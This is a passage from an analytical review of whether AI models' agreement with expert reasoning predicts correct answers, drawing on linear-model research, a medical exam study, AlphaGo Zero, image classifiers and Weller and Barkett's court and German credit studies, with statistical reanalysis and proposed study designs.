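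Dawes found the same pattern among 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. An equally weighted combination of their examination scores, undergraduate grades and previous college's selectivity correlated at 0.48 with professors' later ratings of them. Regression weights did worse, at 0.38, when tested on students outside the sample used to fit them, because small samples give unreliable weights. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19, but Dawes had comparable ratings for just 23 of the students. All of these students had also been admitted, and a committee's ratings usually look less accurate among the people it accepted than among everyone who applied.

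Yu and Kuncel (2020) extended the idea in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* by comparing experts' overall ratings with randomly weighted scores. Psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven scores using 10,000 sets of random positive weights and correlated the combined scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

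| | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, same for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

When every candidate got the same weights, random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the simulations for Company A and in all the simulations for both Company B samples. Changing the weights from one candidate to the next roughly halved the correlation, so Yu and Kuncel attribute the psychologists' poor results mainly to inconsistency. But the random weights still depended on expertise, because the psychologists had supplied the seven scores. The "best" weights look slightly better than they would on new candidates, since Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested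 them on the same people.

Dawes's result suggests that in the Article 6 study, the models least similar to the court were less accurate largely because they counted important cues in the wrong direction. Among models that get the directions right, a rise in similarity from 0.7 to 0.9 might barely change accuracy. If so, an agreement score could help an auditor reject a bad model but not choose between two decent ones.

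Dawes's argument assumes that an increase in any one cue always shifts the prediction in the same direction, whatever the other cues are. Body temperature violates this assumption in sepsis, where an unusually low reading can be as alarming as a fever. An expert can fix this by coding the distance from normal temperature instead. Legal exceptions are harder to handle, because one fact can change what another fact means.

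### Valid reasons that differ from the expert's

Two written reasons can also differ without either being wrong. In the Spanish examination study, four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters each gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each answer option. Another language model, Llama 3.3, compared these reasons with the physician's commentary on 108 questions where the physician's answer matched the official one.

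Depending on the model, 14–18% of the models' reasons for rejecting wrong options were the same as the physician's, 64–74% were different but clinically valid, and 11–21% were wrong, irrelevant or too vague. About four in five of the sound reasons therefore differed from the physician's, and a score based only on agreement would have counted them as failures.

One question described a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips had recently become swollen and rounded, a sign called clubbing. The right answer was lung cancer. The physician ruled out pulmonary fibrosis because it does not cause clubbing so suddenly. MedGemma, a Google model with medical training, ruled it out on the false grounds that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of correct answers included at least one wrong option rejected for an unsound reason. The models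 were no less confident in those answers than in their other correct ones.

The share of valid alternatives is high partly because an option can be wrong in several ways, and a physician writing a short commentary doesn't need to list them all. There may be fewer valid ways to establish the right diagnosis. The study also doesn't compare physicians with each other, so 14–18% could be low or about what a second physician would score.

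No physician checked Llama's labels, and some were mistaken. In a question about diabetic kidney disease, Gemma rejected the statement that heavy protein loss was unlikely, on the grounds that such loss is likely. Llama marked Gemma's reason as wrong, although the physician had given the same one. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues think such errors exaggerate the share of wrong reasons.

Asking for reasons also made the models less accurate. Gemma-3-27B answered 77% of the 108 questions correctly when it gave only the number of an option, but 62% when it had to explain every option. The other three models' accuracy fell by four or five percentage points. The reasons therefore accompany somewhat worse answers than the models would have given without them.

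### Go

The rules of Go determine who wins, so play can be judged without relying on expert opinion. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players.

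The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Move prediction measures whether a program reaches the same decision as an expert. If a whole game is instead treated as one problem, with the moves as steps and the result as the answer, the program that followed expert steps less closely got the better result. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. For example, it learned ladders late, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

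The two kinds of play still had a lot in common. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred some variations that were new to professionals. As it improved from random play, it also became far better than chance at predicting professionals' moves, although it had not trained on any.

### Image classifiers and human vision

Ordinary people can serve as the experts in recognising everyday objects. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image classifiers with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People playing online games picked out the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognise it. The study compared these parts with the pixels that most influenced each classifier's output.

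They divided each correlation by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two randomly chosen halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that a classifier resembled people as closely as people resembled one another. The highest score was 38%, for DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of images correctly but scored 22%, no better than BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly.

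The same pattern appeared in a second set of human maps and in an experiment on how people use what they see. In that experiment, 199 participants had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. More accurate networks behaved less like people as the researchers revealed more of each picture.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations. The best classifiers may have found better ways than people to recognise objects, or they may have learned shortcuts that work only on ImageNet, such as relying on backgrounds that tend to appear with certain objects. Some of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, so higher accuracy on it does not always mean better recognition. If shortcuts are the cause, agreement might predict accuracy better on pictures without them.

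The researchers also trained four networks to rely on the image parts that people had chosen. In one of them, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each), agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by four percentage points. Accuracy also rose in the other three, though only minimally in one. Although more accurate networks agreed less with people, making a network agree more did not reduce its accuracy. Part of the accuracy gain may have come from the general training recipe. Fel and colleagues checked that this recipe alone reproduced the published accuracy of two of the four networks, but they report no such check for the transformer.

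In a later study, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer on maps of where people look when they view photographs freely. The model's attention became more human-like on all five measures, and more so than that of a control model trained on maps paired with the wrong pictures. It had favoured large objects before the training, but afterwards it favoured small ones, as people do. But its accuracy did not change on ImageNet, on distorted images or on objects photographed from unusual angles.

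Accuracy stayed stable partly because Knights updated only the attention weights, about a third of the network, and penalised any change in the final representation that the network uses to classify an image. The penalty protects accuracy but leaves little room to improve it. The human data may also matter. Fel and colleagues used parts of images that people had chosen as helpful for recognition, whereas people looking freely at a photograph may look at a face or a small object that they don't need in order to name what the picture shows.

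Knights tried a similar method on ResNet-50, an older type of network. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and agreement fell too, from a correlation of 0.39 to 0.11. The training made the network less accurate without producing the agreement it was meant to produce, so the result does not show that human-like attention harms accuracy.

### Below and above expert level

One could reply that AlphaGo Zero and the best image classifiers had little left to learn from people, and that agreement may still predict correctness in weaker models, which have more to learn. AlphaGo Zero's moves became more like those of professionals as it improved from random play, and the image classifier that agreed most with people was far from the least accurate.

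A simple calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose an expert is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and a model reaches the expert's decision whenever it shares the expert's reasoning and the opposite decision whenever it doesn't. Suppose also that the expert and the model make mistakes independently.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy when its reasoning agrees with the expert's | 90% | 97% |
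| Accuracy when it does not | 37% | 69% |
| Accuracy if it always followed the expert | 80% | 80% |

Following the expert would raise the weaker model's accuracy by ten percentage points and lower the stronger model's by ten. But for both models, agreement with the expert in a particular case would still be evidence that the decision is correct, because two independent judges rarely make the same mistake. A hospital might therefore be right to review the cases where the stronger model disagrees with its doctors, even if training the model to imitate them would make it less accurate.

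The result depends heavily on whether the model's errors are independent of the expert's. Models learn partly from what experts wrote, so they may share the experts' mistakes. Suppose the stronger model corrects half of the expert's mistakes, repeats the rest and makes none of its own. It would then be right in 89% of the cases where the two agree and in every case where they differ, so agreement would make the model slightly less likely to be right. Where several sound arguments lead to the same decision, as in the Spanish examination, a doctor would learn less from a model's departure from the expert's reasoning than in either example.

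To find the point at which agreement with expert reasoning stops predicting correctness, researchers would need independent evidence of the right answers, such as biopsy results or records of whether borrowers later defaulted. Experts would have to decide the same cases so that their accuracy is known. The models should range from clearly worse than the experts to clearly better, and could include versions of one model saved at different stages of training.

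Comparing a model's accuracy with the experts' would be most informative in cases where their decisions differ. Following the experts would improve the model as long as they are right more often in those cases, but would make it worse once the model is. To test whether agreement still identifies reliable decisions, researchers would need to separately compare the model's accuracy with and without agreement among cases of similar difficulty. Several experts should give their reasons for each case, so that researchers can distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that has found an argument that only some experts would use.

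## Why the relation differs between domains

Weller and Barkett think agreement with expert reasoning may predict correctness in some fields and not in others. They expect a strong relation where experts apply stable, public standards, and a weak one where past decisions reflect contested social judgements.

### The stable-standards explanation

The European Court of Human Rights publishes its reasons, and its later judgments build on earlier ones. Judgments, textbooks and commentary explain why a long delay or the lack of a lawyer counts against the state, so a model can learn the court's priorities in training. Since the court applies them fairly consistently, a model that has learned them should predict its rulings better than one that hasn't.

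A bank's past lending may not have followed any such public doctrine. Its loan officers may have combined sound signs of risk, such as the length of a loan, with their attitudes towards women, older people or foreign workers. Those attitudes would have varied between officers, and the law has since restricted their use in lending. A model trained mostly on recent text would have learned different attitudes.

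Some results from other studies fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues found that better reasoning was associated with correct final orders in Korean judgments, after excluding cases likely to depend on a judge's discretion. Raina and colleagues found almost no relation in freedom-of-expression cases, where the court must decide what is "necessary in a democratic society". That question arguably leaves more room for disagreement than whether a trial took too long.

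Weller and Barkett name two findings that would refute their explanation: a strong correlation in a domain with clearly contested norms, and no relation in a domain with a legitimate standard. They also respond to the objection that they picked their two domains to produce a contrast. They say they chose the domains before examining the results, based on available data, institutional prominence and differences in structure.

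### The German credit study

The credit data cover 1,000 people, 700 labelled "good" and 300 "bad", with 20 cues such as savings, age and loan size. Five of the ten models from the Article 6 study rated every applicant, with and without guidance. Weller and Barkett compared the models on a balanced subset of 600, where guessing would be right half the time. A regression on the cues classified 71.5% of this subset correctly, which they treat as the ceiling for a model that has learned the right weights.

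| Model | Similarity before guidance | Similarity after a description of the bank's priorities | Accuracy before guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | 48.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | 44.2% |

The description raised similarity by 0.13 on average, but accuracy stayed near chance. Similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.77 across models and conditions, but this fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Weller and Barkett therefore conclude that agreement does not reliably predict accuracy in credit.

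In the table, the five models' similarity and accuracy before guidance correlate at about 0.95, or about 0.98 without GPT-5.4-nano. The drop to 0.36 must therefore come from the guided results, where similarity rose and accuracy did not rise with it. This is evidence that raising agreement through instructions failed to improve accuracy, but it does not show that agreement and accuracy were unrelated across models.

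However, neither of these high correlations is strong evidence for a relation. The 95% interval for the five models runs from about 0.43 to nearly 1. Without GPT-5.4-nano, the models differ by only 0.10 in similarity and about five percentage points in accuracy. The similarity scores are also noisy. Each score compares two lists of about 60 weights, one for each category of each cue, and two unrelated lists of that length would usually have a similarity between −0.26 and 0.26. All five models' scores fall within that range.

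### What the labels record

The stable-standards explanation assumes that the credit labels reflect loan officers' judgement. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the version that Weller and Barkett cite, describes people only as "good or bad credit risks" and does not specify who classified them.

Later documentation of the dataset is clearer. Grömping's *South German Credit Data* (2019) corrected the coding. The corrected version, *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), defines the label as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. A German code table, the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, describes 1,000 former borrowers, 30% of whom could not repay as agreed. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the bank had judged all of them creditworthy and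 granted them loans between 1973 and 1975.

The labels therefore record repayment. The loan officers approved all 1,000 loans in the data, so no regression on these decisions can recover their priorities. The weights that Weller and Barkett attribute to the bank instead describe how the cues relate to repayment. This means their credit study compares models with an outcome, unlike their court study, which compares models with experts. The low similarity scores show that the models did not weight the cues in line with repayment, but not whether the models would have agreed with the officers.

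The officers influenced the data by choosing who received a loan. Suppose they lent to people without savings only if those people had secure jobs. Savings would then look less important among borrowers than among all applicants. This could distort the fitted weights, but the weights still would not describe the officers' reasoning.

The dataset does contain one trace of expert judgement. According to the University of Hamburg table, the codes for the categories are points based on the assessments of experienced loan officers. The officers' ranking can be compared with repayment:

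| Points | Current account | Share who repaid | Most valuable property | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 51% | None known | 79% |
| 2 | No balance, or overdrawn | 61% | Car or other | 69% |
| 3 | Under 200 marks | 78% | Building savings or life insurance | 69% |
| 4 | 200 marks or more, or a salary account for at least a year | 88% | House or land | 56% |

The officers' ranking of accounts matched repayment, but their ranking of property was the reverse of the repayment order. Property owners may have taken larger loans, or the bank may have accepted weaker applicants if they owned a house, so the property figures don't prove the officers wrong. The repayment shares are also too low, because the sample contains a higher proportion of bad loans than the bank actually had.

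These points would allow a better test than the original study. Researchers could use them as the expert standard and use repayment to judge whether decisions were correct, so the two standards would come from different sources. However, the points show only the order of the categories within each cue, not how the officers weighed one cue against another.

### Descriptions that may have misled the models

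The 1994 documentation also describes several codes wrongly, which matters for any model that reads the descriptions.

| Cue and code | 1994 description | German code table | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, 1 | Below zero | No account | 139 of 274 (51%) |
| Account, 4 | No account | 200 marks or more, or a salary account | 348 of 394 (88%) |
| Credit history, 0 | No loans taken, or all repaid duly | Slow repayment in the past | 15 of 40 (38%) |
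| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | Earlier loans from this bank repaid without problems | 243 of 293 (83%) |
| Property, 1 | Real estate | None known | 222 of 282 (79%) |
| Property, 4 | Unknown or none | House or land | 87 of 154 (56%) |

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that such errors affect only the interpretation of numerical results. That is true of an ordinary algorithm, which learns only from the codes, but a language model uses their meaning. The description "critical account", for example, is a good reason to refuse a loan, but in this dataset it belongs to the borrowers with the best record at the bank.

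Weller and Barkett do not reproduce the profiles they used, so it is unclear whether the five models read the wrong descriptions. They mention "corrected cue-value coefficients" without explaining the correction. They also date the lending to the 1990s, when the repository received the data, but it took place in the 1970s.

Wrong descriptions would explain two puzzling results. First, GPT-5.4-nano was right in only 44.2% of 600 balanced cases, and guessing would do that badly less than 1% of the time. A model with no knowledge of credit should do no worse than guessing, but one that treated good signs as bad could. Second, the guidance nearly doubled the models' reliance on account status, from a share of 0.18 to 0.35, yet their similarity to the repayment weights did not rise well above zero, as it should have if they had used this cue in the right direction.

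The errors would not always lower accuracy. For property, the 1994 description, unlike the corrected one, gives the direction most people would expect. Rerunning the study with the corrected descriptions would settle the matter and take only 5,000 decisions per condition.

### Why agreement on protected attributes may be undesirable

Suppose the labels recorded officers' decisions, and the officers had refused women whose finances were as good as those of the men they accepted. A model with a similarity of 1 would refuse the same women, and every refusal would be scored as correct because it matched the labels. Weller and Barkett therefore do not treat high agreement as a goal in credit. They propose using fitted weights to audit a model, since two models with equal accuracy may rely on sex or nationality to very different degrees.

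This concern remains even though the labels were found to record repayment. A lender could find that a protected attribute predicts default and still have no right to use it. Agreeing with the fitted weights might then make a model's decisions more accurate but unlawful.

The evidence about these attributes is poor, though. In the repayment weights, the attribute for personal status and sex had a share of 0.16, slightly more than foreign-worker status. But sex cannot be recovered from the data, because the same code is used for single men and for women who are married, separated or divorced. The foreign-worker cue depends on 37 people, about 18 of whom would be in the balanced subset.

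Of the 37 foreign workers among the 1,000 borrowers, 33 repaid (89%), compared with 69% of everyone else. The 1994 version of the data reverses the code for foreign workers, so it labels the other 963 borrowers as foreign workers and makes foreign workers look like the worse risk. The high repayment rate might be a sign of past discrimination, since a bank that demands more of foreign applicants will lend only to the safest of them. Testing this would require records of the applicants the bank refused.

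Weller and Barkett found that the guidance increased the models' reliance on some factors but not others. Reliance on account status rose, as did reliance on loan duration (from 0.06 to 0.18) and loan amount (from 0.08 to 0.16). Reliance on personal status and sex barely changed (from 0.08 to 0.07), and reliance on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models had learned that sex and nationality should not affect lending. This is the most specific evidence that contested norms affect the relation.

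A simpler explanation is that the models followed the guidance for the cues it described as strong and paid less attention to the moderate ones. Weller and Barkett do not report whether the models came to rely more on housing, property and time in a job, which would test this explanation because these cues had about the same weight as the protected attributes. They acknowledge that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, regardless of its ethics, and propose checking whether the resistance is limited to protected attributes.

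### Approval rates

A model's accuracy also depends on how many applicants it approves. If it rates a share *g* of a balanced sample as good, its accuracy cannot exceed

1 − |*g* − 0.5|.

This is why DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy could not exceed 55.5%. In one of the guided conditions, Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved too few applicants compared with the historical rate of 70%. It then approved 99.5% of them, which would limit its accuracy to 50.5%.

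The phi coefficient, the correlation between two lists of yes-or-no answers, partly corrects for this. On a balanced sample it is

*φ* = (accuracy − 0.5) / √(*g*(1 − *g*)).

| Model | Rated as good | Highest possible accuracy | Actual accuracy | *φ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 59.2% | 53.5% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 87.5% | 48.8% | −0.02 |
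| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 82.0% | 48.3% | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 99.5% | 44.2% | −0.12 |

The two most cautious models were better at identifying people who would repay than their accuracy suggests. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 33 people, and its accuracy implies that 24 of them repaid. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 55, of whom 38 repaid. Both results would be unlikely if the models had approved people at random.

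Approval rates therefore help explain the low accuracy of these two models, but not that of the other three, which could have been much more accurate with the approval rates they had. Approval rates also do not explain the relation between similarity and accuracy before guidance, because similarity correlates with *φ* at about 0.90, nearly as strongly as with accuracy.

### How well the cues predict the answer

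Differences in cue strength do not explain the contrast between the domains. Agreement cannot improve accuracy much if the cues hardly predict the answer, but the credit cues were the stronger set. The regression on repayment had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.714 for the regression on the court's rulings. The credit figure was also measured more strictly, by cross-validation.

The lens model equation gives the same result. With the rough values used earlier for predictability and consistency, an increase of 0.1 in similarity should raise accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points in either domain. A model with a similarity of 0.84 to the repayment weights, equal to GPT-5.4-mini's similarity to the court's weights, should be right about 65% of the time.

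None of the models came close to doing so, and their similarity scores hardly varied. Across the range of those scores, the equation predicts a difference in accuracy of about five percentage points, compared with about 19 for the same five models in the court study.

The models also ranked differently across domains. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were closest to the court, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were closest to the repayment weights. If this is more than noise, a hospital or a bank cannot assume a model that agrees with one kind of expert will agree with another.

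### Domains and methods compared

The next table compares the credit study with studies from other fields. The T-FIX figures are based on each model's average agreement and average performance with the plain prompt, taken from the tables published by Havaldar and colleagues. Where performance is measured as squared error, the sign is reversed so that a positive correlation always means higher agreement went with better answers.

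| Domain and study | Basis of comparison | Answer key | Level and sample | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: Weller and Barkett | Fitted weights | Court's rulings | 10 models, 3 conditions | 0.85 |
| Law: Raina and colleagues | Completeness of written analysis | Court's rulings | 60 answers from 1 model | 0.08 |
| Law: Lee and colleagues | Conclusions on each issue | Final orders | Issues and cases, 12 models | Positive |
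| Credit: Weller and Barkett | Fitted weights, with repayment in place of experts | Repayment | 5 models, up to 3 conditions | 0.77 overall, 0.95 before guidance |
| Medicine: Bassett and colleagues | Written reasoning | Panel's diagnosis | 3,033 outputs from 10 models | 0.85 across outputs, 0.94 across models |
| Medicine: Havaldar and colleagues | Claims matched to expert criteria | Surgeons' markings, cardiac arrest, sepsis | 6 models per task | 0.70, 0.50, −0.92 |
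| Cosmology: Havaldar and colleagues | Claims matched to expert criteria | Properties of the universe, type of object | 6 models per task | −0.30, 0.65 |
| Psychology: Havaldar and colleagues | Claims matched to expert criteria | Politeness ratings, emotion labels | 6 models per task | −0.47, −0.46 |
| Mathematics: Wang and colleagues | Pattern of steps matched to reference chains | Known answers | 8 models | 0.88 |

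The correlations differ as much within medicine as between any two domains. Across models, they range from 0.94 in the Johannesburg records to −0.92 for sepsis. Clinical standards cannot explain this difference, because both studies concern hospital patients and used specialists to set the standard.

Most of the T-FIX correlations are probably noise. With six models, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the sepsis correlation is. It could also be noise, because the models' accuracy on sepsis ranged over just six percentage points and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points. Seven independent tests also have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result when no relation exists.

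The influence of method is clearest in law, because the correlations of 0.85 and 0.08 concern the same court, which publishes its standards for both articles. Differences between fair-trial and freedom-of-expression law may contribute to the gap, but nobody has applied the same method to both.

Fitted weights, however, gave strong positive correlations in both law and credit before guidance, as expected from the lens model equation. The high figures in Johannesburg may also be partly due to the method, since the same jury scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning.

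Of the differences between domains, the effect of guidance is the most likely to be real, because Weller and Barkett used the same procedure in both. Describing the court's priorities brought GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 much closer to the court. Describing the repayment weights moved GPT-5.4-nano by only 0.19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.01. Stable public standards could explain the difference, but so could wrong descriptions of the cues.

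The stable-standards explanation remains untested, although the existing results appear to meet both conditions for refuting it. Credit, which Weller and Barkett consider contested, has a correlation of 0.95 before guidance, but the credit labels do not record contested judgements. Cosmology has legitimate standards and shows no consistent relation, but six models are too few to rule out a relation.

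### A study that could separate the explanations

A proper test would apply one method in many domains and vary the stability of the standards independently of how well the cues predict the answer. Weller and Barkett suggest clinical guidelines, hiring rubrics and audit standards as further domains. They also cite a 2003 study by Smith, Gilhooly and Walker, who compared guidelines for treating depression with the weights behind individual practitioners' prescriptions. Such a comparison could show how closely experts follow a public standard.

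Researchers would need four kinds of case. The examples are guesses, and researchers would have to measure both properties in a domain before placing it in the table.

| | Cues predict the outcome well | Cues predict the outcome poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, public standard | Emergency triage under a published protocol | Audits that look for rare frauds under published rules |
| Contested or unwritten standard | Lending by officers with no shared policy | Hiring by managers with no shared rubric |

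Domains differ in many ways at once, so it would also help to vary each property within a single domain. Withholding the strongest cues from both the experts and the models would make the outcome harder to predict without changing the standard. To vary the standard, researchers could compare decisions made before and after a hospital adopted a protocol, or compare decisions between officers who share a policy and officers who do not.

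Researchers would have experts and models decide the same cases, then check their decisions against a later outcome. Hiring is a practical domain for this because researchers can compare assessors' ratings with later job performance, as Yu and Kuncel did. In lending and hiring, outcomes are missing for the people the experts rejected, so the study would need some cases that the organisation had accepted at random.

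The models should give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Researchers could then measure accuracy with the AUC, or set each model's threshold so that all of them approve the same share of cases. Someone who knows the field should check the description of every cue before any model reads it.

The number of models matters more than the number of cases. To distinguish a correlation of 0.85 in one domain from 0.5 in another with 80% power, a study would need about 35 independent models in each domain. Versions of the same model would add less information than independent models because they tend to make similar decisions.

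Correlations alone would still be misleading, since they rise as the models differ more from one another. Researchers should also report the slope, which is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each 0.1 increase in similarity to the experts. If Weller and Barkett are right, the slope will be steeper under stable standards than under contested ones, even when the cues predict the outcome equally well. If predictability matters instead, the slope will flatten whenever researchers withhold strong cues, whatever the standard. If the contrast between law and credit came mainly from how much the models differed, the slopes will be similar across domains while the correlations vary.
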